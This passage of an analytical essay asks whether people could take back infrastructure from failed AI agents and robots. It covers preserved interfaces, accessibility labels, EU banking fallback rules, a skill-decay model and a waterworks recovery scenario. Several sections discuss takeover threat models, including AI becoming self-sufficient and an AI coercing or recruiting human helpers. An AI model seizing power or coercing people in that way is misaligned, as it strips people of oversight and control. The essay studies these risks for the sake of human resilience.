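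Keeping a generated screen would solve much of this. If the agent writes an ordinary web page that calls the API directly, and someone saves it, the page can keep working after the agent fails. A company could, at low cost, have its agents produce one standard screen for each important task, test it and store it on its own computers. A screen that needs the AI model to respond to every click would not work as a backup.

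Keeping a fixed form underneath a new interface has a similar benefit. According to Salesforce, water treatment inspectors at one of its customers now dictate their findings during a site visit, and software puts each detail into the right field. Salesforce says this takes 20 minutes, down from two to four hours of writing. If the dictation failed, the inspectors could presumably still file a report by typing into the same fields, though it would take longer.

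### Screens that last because nothing else exists

Agents can use some old programs only through the screen. *Why I’m Still Bullish on GUI Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a typical company finance system in which employees log in to a remote Windows desktop and use a decades-old program to approve reimbursements and export reports. The program has no API, and security rules prevent anyone from adding one. An agent that reads the screen and moves the mouse can do this work without any change to the system.

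A person could take over from a failed agent most easily in this case, because the agent has been using the screen, which is the complete working interface. An employee with a login could process the next reimbursement immediately. Screen-using agents may also prolong the life of such systems by removing one reason to replace them.

That protection lasts only as long as the old program does. This can be decades, as with the US government systems that GAO examined, but the replacement will almost certainly have an API. Engineers may not have to wait for a replacement, because they can sometimes add commands to a program that was never meant to have them, as with the *Slay the Spire II* wrapper. To do this, they need permission to run their own code inside the program, which a strict finance department may refuse.

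### Labels that help people and agents

Blind people often use the web with a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud. It relies on the accessibility tree, the text outline that some agents also read. The outline gives each element a role, such as "button," and a name, such as "Pay now." If a developer uses a shopping cart icon as a button and doesn't label it, the screen reader can announce only "button," and an agent gets no more information from the same outline.

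Site owners who want business from agents therefore have a new reason to label their pages properly. Google has added a check for this to Lighthouse, Chrome's tool for testing web pages, according to AI Agent Store (2026), a vendor's news digest. The check tests whether elements have names and whether the outline is intact. It also tests whether the page supports WebMCP.

Suppose a shop takes 1,000 orders a day, 700 of them from agents that read the outline of its ordinary pages. If an update removes the label from the payment button, hundreds of orders fail and the shop fixes the mistake that afternoon. If those agents use a separate interface instead, the same mistake affects only the few customers who use screen readers, and the shop might not notice for months.

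Apple's Safari team opposes WebMCP partly for this reason. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the team's view that a page that is hard for agents to use has a flaw, which developers should fix in the code that people, assistive technology and agents share. The team adds that describing the same actions a second time won't make agents reliable. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, quotes a passage noting that nobody can guarantee that an action does what its description says it does.

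WebMCP's supporters reply that better labels are not enough. A developer who works on Shopify's online stores listed actions such as searching a store's policies and switching between versions of a product, and saw no practical way to turn all of them into standard page elements. The Google engineer added that Apple's own assistant, Siri, controls Mac applications through actions that their developers declare, even though Mac applications are known for good accessibility. This weakens Apple's case that shared labels could be enough. The worry about incentives remains, because a shop that adopts WebMCP to meet a real need can still neglect its labels afterward.

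Agents could help some disabled people, for example by choosing dates for someone who can't use an on-screen calendar. But a person who can complete a booking only through an agent depends on that agent, and W3C's *APA minutes* (2026), from a group that works on accessibility, note that people may not want agents switched on all the time, for privacy or security reasons. Another problem, according to one of the WebMCP reviewers, is that developers had begun to put text for agents into labels meant for people, so a screen reader might read out instructions that make no sense to its user.

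Shared labels protect people only if agents visit the same pages people do. Many site owners try to block automated visitors because they slow the site down or copy its content. The usual defense is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Lù and colleagues point out that these puzzles have become harder as agents have improved, and now keep out some people too. Blocking also treats an agent helping a blind customer buy a train ticket the same as a program that copies the whole site.

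A site that blocks agents from its pages and sends them to a separate interface may run better for human visitors in the short term, but its income from agents no longer depends on the pages. If the site let well-behaved agents identify themselves and use the ordinary pages, that income would still depend on the pages, though the agents would use more computing and, until they improve further, make more errors.

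### What happened to Europe's banking pages

European banks have already had a version of this dispute. In the 2000s, payment companies such as Germany's Sofort began logging in to customers' online banking with the customers' passwords. Their programs read the pages and filled in transfers, much as a screen-using agent would. Banks objected that they couldn't tell these programs from their customers, and some tried to block the programs.

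The EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, gave licensed companies a right to this access if the customer agrees. Detailed rules, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, have applied since September 2019. A bank may let these companies use its customer pages, if they can identify themselves, or build a dedicated interface for them. A dedicated interface must be as available and as fast as the customer pages.

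A bank that builds a dedicated interface must also plan for its failure. If five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds each, the companies may presume the interface is down. They can then use the customer pages again until it works. National regulators can exempt a bank from this fallback if, among other conditions, its dedicated interface has been in wide use for at least three months and the bank fixes problems promptly. If the bank later falls short for more than two weeks, the regulator must withdraw the exemption, and the bank has at most two months to set up the fallback.

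In 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing these rules. Under its proposal, most banks would have to provide a dedicated interface but would no longer have to keep a permanent fallback, because maintaining two routes for the same companies is expensive.

Banks kept their customer pages and phone apps because customers wanted to see their balances and move money themselves. When a budgeting app loses its connection, its user can therefore still log in to the bank and pay the rent. Customers also normally have to confirm a payment with the bank, even when another company starts it. The fallback gave banks a legal reason to keep their customer pages usable by outside programs, but PSD2 doesn't require a bank to offer online banking, because the right of access covers only accounts that customers can already reach online. If most customers left all their banking to agents, banks would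 have much less reason to maintain those pages, and the access rules wouldn't require them to.

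## Whether surviving controls would let people take over again

If a budgeting app fails, one person can take over in a few minutes by using the bank's own page. Taking a whole service back from machines requires much more. People need six things to operate something: working controls, readable information, a manageable pace, authority, skill and enough staff. A preserved interface supplies the first two but helps far less with the other four.

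### What a handwheel does and doesn't protect

Pace is the best protected of the four. A humanoid can't spin a handwheel much faster than a person can, so drop-in automation tends to keep physical work at a speed people could match. The decisions behind that work may still speed up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI labor to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Suppose the robots at a waterworks start and stop its pumps every few minutes to follow the price of electricity. A human crew could run the pumps on a slower schedule and pay a higher bill, unless other machines depended on the fast schedule.

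Surviving controls would work for robots as well as people. If a person turned a handwheel, a robot that was still running could turn it back.

Skills fade even if the controls survive, and people may stop learning them before any robot arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers see little point in training for jobs they expect machines to take. A college might close its water treatment course years before the local plant automates.

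Some skills last better than others. In studies, airline pilots retained the hand movements of flying well but became worse at keeping track of the flight. A returning operator might likewise still turn a valve smoothly but choose the wrong one.

Surviving controls don't ensure that enough people will be available to use them, since equipment built for forty workers still needs about forty. Frimpong adds that after an organization removes an AI system, its managers may have less confidence in human decisions. They might then hesitate to let even a competent crew take over.

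People don't need to keep every skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence," in which people can observe how much they rely on AI and keep the abilities their roles still require. By this standard, a town could let its engineers forget how to draw up a maintenance schedule, as long as someone could still dose the water safely.

### The fear that dependence becomes permanent

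Kulveit and colleagues worry about much more than lost skills. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work, so even an autocrat has to keep soldiers, officials and taxpayers reasonably content. If AI does the work, the systems no longer need people's labor, and people have less power to steer them because they have less money to spend and less labor to withhold.

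People could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby for rules that let them replace more, and governments that rely on taxes from AI have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can neglect their taxpayers because they hardly need their taxes. People might stay rich for a long time while losing influence, or might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues think that regaining it could become impossible, but that people can still intervene now.

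Surviving controls are a weak answer to the argument that people's safety depends on others needing their work. An owner with reliable robots doesn't need human operators, even if people could easily turn the valves. The controls might still help a town in a dispute with its robot supplier, because a town that can run its own waterworks is harder to threaten.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on competition. It argues that companies that let AI make decisions outpace those that don't, and that soon only more AI can keep up with the operations AI manages. Eventually, essential infrastructure can't run without AI, people would lose their livelihoods if the AI were switched off, and they "lose the skills needed to reassert command." The paper compares this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison supports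 the claim that switching AI off would be harmful, but not the claim that people would lose the skills to take command, because people still run the grid even though society depends on it.

Both papers reason from incentives and don't measure how hard it would be to reverse the process. In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki set a more demanding test, which is whether people can reverse delegation in practice, since a right to withdraw it may be only nominal. They also point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that the loss of control is permanent has to explain why every realistic way of regaining it would remain unavailable.

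According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people's practical ability to intervene depends on whether they can find the process that is causing trouble, see what it is doing, get the authority to act and isolate the parts involved. It also depends on how much society relies on the process and whether an independent fallback exists. Equipment that people can operate contributes to that fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki also recommend retaining human expertise and testing the transition, both of which an owner could neglect even while maintaining the manual controls.

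### A model of losing and regaining skill

In March 2026, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to give this worry a mathematical form. Their model has two changing quantities. H is people's capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full. D is the share of tasks that they delegate to AI. A third quantity, K, is the AI's capability on the same scale as H, and it stays fixed. Capability changes at this rate:

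dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, whose speed depends on α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, which is why the formula contains 1 − D. They learn faster when they already know something, and more slowly as they approach full skill. The small number ε lets them start again from nothing, with the help of schools or training. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Delegation has its own equation:

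dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ(1 − D)D²

In the model, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (with strength γ) and when others around them delegate (with strength δ). The equations form a feedback loop, because delegating lowers H, which widens the AI's lead and encourages more delegation.

Recovery starts slowly, unlike forgetting, because learning depends on existing skill. If the AI disappears, so that D is 0, and ε is 0.01, the model's usual value, people at half capability learn at a rate of 0.51 × 0.5 × α, or about 0.26α. At zero capability the rate is 0.01α, roughly 25 times slower. By the first equation, people need about 4.6/α units of time to climb from zero to half capability, but only 1.1/α if they start from a quarter. More than three-quarters of the time from zero to half is therefore spent reaching a quarter.

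Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps with AI of different strengths:

| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The steep drop around 0.85 is called the enrichment paradox, after a model in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilizes predators and their prey. Other settings move the threshold to between 0.82 and 0.92. The threshold comes partly from chance. In the equations without random events, fully skilled people who delegate nothing stay that way as long as K is below 1, but in the simulation random events push some of them into dependence.

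Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate for each of four fields to a single result, so the model was almost certain to match those results. For example, after 19 experienced doctors had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks, their detection rate for precancerous growths without it was 21 percent lower. That gives a β of −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 a week. For pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on a test as a 38 percent loss of average capability, which is a rough approximation.

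Park and colleagues also matched the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The fit is close for a model with only three adjustable numbers, but scores fell for other reasons too. The test also used only the first equation and took internet adoption as an input, so it did not test the feedback between skill and delegation that produces the threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports the decay rates but that the threshold is still a hypothesis.

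Their claim about recovery is even less secure. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their own simulations give recovery times of 28 to 78 time units, depending on ε. If a unit is a month, 78 units are six and a half years. The learning rate from the mathematics scores is 0.013, apparently per year, which would mean about 350 years to go from zero to half capability. But national exam averages are a poor guide to how quickly adults can learn a trade.

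The model's result that practice preserves skill is more believable, because Bainbridge gave similar advice and some classroom evidence supports it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers didn't show the decline that other students did. In the simulation, with K at 0.9, working without AI one day in five raises final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. To keep more than half, they need to work without AI two days in five.

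Another model, in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), also has a threshold. Learners who start above it end up with independent skill, and those who start below it come to rely on AI. But two models can agree because they make similar assumptions, and people may respond to AI in ways that neither model includes. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that someone who delegates routine work may use the time saved to become a better supervisor. Park and colleagues tested a version of this with two skills and found a gain that lasted only while the AI was good at one of them.

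### How surviving controls still help

Park and colleagues' model doesn't include equipment, so it can't show whether keeping the controls would speed up recovery. The argument that it would is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

Retraining should be quicker on a plant that still matches its old manuals and what its retired staff remember. If the owner has removed the controls, someone must design and install new ones before anyone can practice. If that takes nine months and training takes three, a crew needs a year instead of three months. Park and colleagues recommend training programs, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε above about 0.10. In their equation, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 halves the time needed to go from no skill to half capability. A working plant to practice on would plausibly help too.

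Human-sized equipment also lets people take work back from robots gradually. A worker could take over the filters during the day while robots handle the pumps and the night shift, then train a second worker for the next job. A gradual return like this may not be possible on a sealed production line.

If one company's humanoids fail, another company's humanoids, rather than people, could take over the same valves, but a plant built around one supplier's private connections might have to wait for that supplier. Much simpler machines could also do some of the work. If electric motors on timers could turn the valves at five of the imaginary waterworks' eight posts, staffing the other three day and night would take 13 people, instead of the 34 needed for all eight.

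A second robot maker is little help if its robots run on the same AI model as the first. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards sharing a model, a data source or infrastructure can fail together. A town that wants a real alternative has to check what its backup robots share with the ones it already uses. A cheap timer has the advantage of sharing almost nothing with the robots in use.

### How the same equipment could help AI do without people

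If any capable robot can use the existing valves, AI systems may also need people less. The end point is a self-sufficient AI population, which Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, described in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. It is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, mines and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself if every person suddenly died. Cotra thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

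She chose this milestone because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would also end its own existence. She thinks AI could take over before then, while still relying on people for some physical work. Reaching the milestone also depends on what companies have built. An AI might be able to run a power plant with robots, but if people are still doing that work when they disappear, the robots may not be there to replace them.

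In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Much of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Cotra thinks the main limit on humanoids is their ability to think, which is improving fast. Lee has doubts about their hands, and stronger doubts that they can match the human body's durability and low running costs. Six years before the debate, he saw simple delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Once someone builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, he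 expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace workers cheaply, but note that robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software.

They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent particular problems on particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee's example is a guess, but it applies to people as much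 as to AI. If Cotra is right, the specialists' knowledge could end up mainly in AI systems, and people trying to run the factories again would lack it, as in Lee's example.

Lee thinks the need for people depends on the kind of robot. He expects specialized machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while a person carries parts, makes repairs or unloads the truck, so people would remain essential. If owners could instead put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could see that share reaching 100 percent after a decade or so.

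Drop-in automation preserves the most controls for people, but it may also be the quickest way to make people unnecessary. A mine that must be rebuilt before robots can run it will need miners until the work is finished, while one whose ladders, levers and trucks already suit humanoids will need miners only until enough humanoids arrive. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's influence comes from being needed, drop-in automation weakens that influence sooner, even though miners could still operate everything in the mine.

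How much sooner suitable equipment would bring self-sufficiency depends on what is in short supply. If good robots remain scarce for decades, as Lee expects, it won't be much sooner. If robots become plentiful quickly, rebuilding the equipment could be the slower step. Lee also mentions a compromise in which cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands use machines with bigger knobs, which people could turn too.

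AI might go through a period of needing only a few people before it needs none. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit enough helpers. She describes unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, which resembles the first stage of Forethought's scenario. Lee thinks such a society would need far more than a thousand people because the work is scattered, so that if a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there.

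### A water plant after fifteen years

Suppose humanoids have run the imaginary waterworks for fifteen years, and every valve, gauge and label is intact. Then a fault stops all the robots at once, and the town calls back its old crew. The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show which shortages matter most.

When the robots arrived, the plant had forty operators, one of each age from 25 to 64. Fifteen of them are now 65 or older. Of the other 25, eight still live nearby and agree to return. The town has to recruit 26 more people to fill all eight posts around the clock.

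| Time since the robots stopped | What the crew has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Working valves and gauges, old manuals, eight former operators, emergency permission from the town | Recent practice, staff for half the posts, knowledge of what the robots changed, some software passwords |
| One month | 26 recruits who can do routine jobs under supervision, temporary licenses, the missing passwords, notes on which valves stick | Anyone but the eight veterans who can handle an unusual fault, cover for illness |
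| One year | A full crew with licenses and experience of every season | Practice with rare emergencies, and parts or chemicals if the suppliers' robots have also stopped |

On the first day, the eight veterans can cover four posts by working twelve-hour shifts without days off. If they can produce 15 percent of the normal 20 million liters a day and the town halves its use, a full reservoir again lasts almost three days.

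The weeks after that are the hardest. If output rises steadily from 15 to 50 percent over the first month, the town falls 105 million liters short, more than five times what the reservoir holds. It would need tankers, deeper cuts or water from its neighbors. The intact valves make recovery possible within a month, but the stored water runs out long before then.

Regular practice would greatly reduce the shortage. Suppose the town had kept a trained reserve crew that ran the plant by hand for a week each year. If the crew could start at 40 percent of normal output and reach 50 percent in ten days, the total shortage would be 10 million liters, or half a reservoir.

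A working AI assistant could also help by reading the gauges through a recruit's phone and explaining what to do next, much as in Cotra's example with the earpieces. The recruits could learn the job as they went, though the town would still depend on AI, just on a different system from the one that failed. If the assistant used the same model as the robots, it might have stopped working on the same day.

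A town whose plant has stopped can borrow operators from its neighbors, unless their plants have stopped too. If the fault hit 500 such plants, they would need 17,000 operators and have only 4,000 veterans. The crews would also need chlorine, and if robots had been running the chlorine factory, it would need a human crew first.
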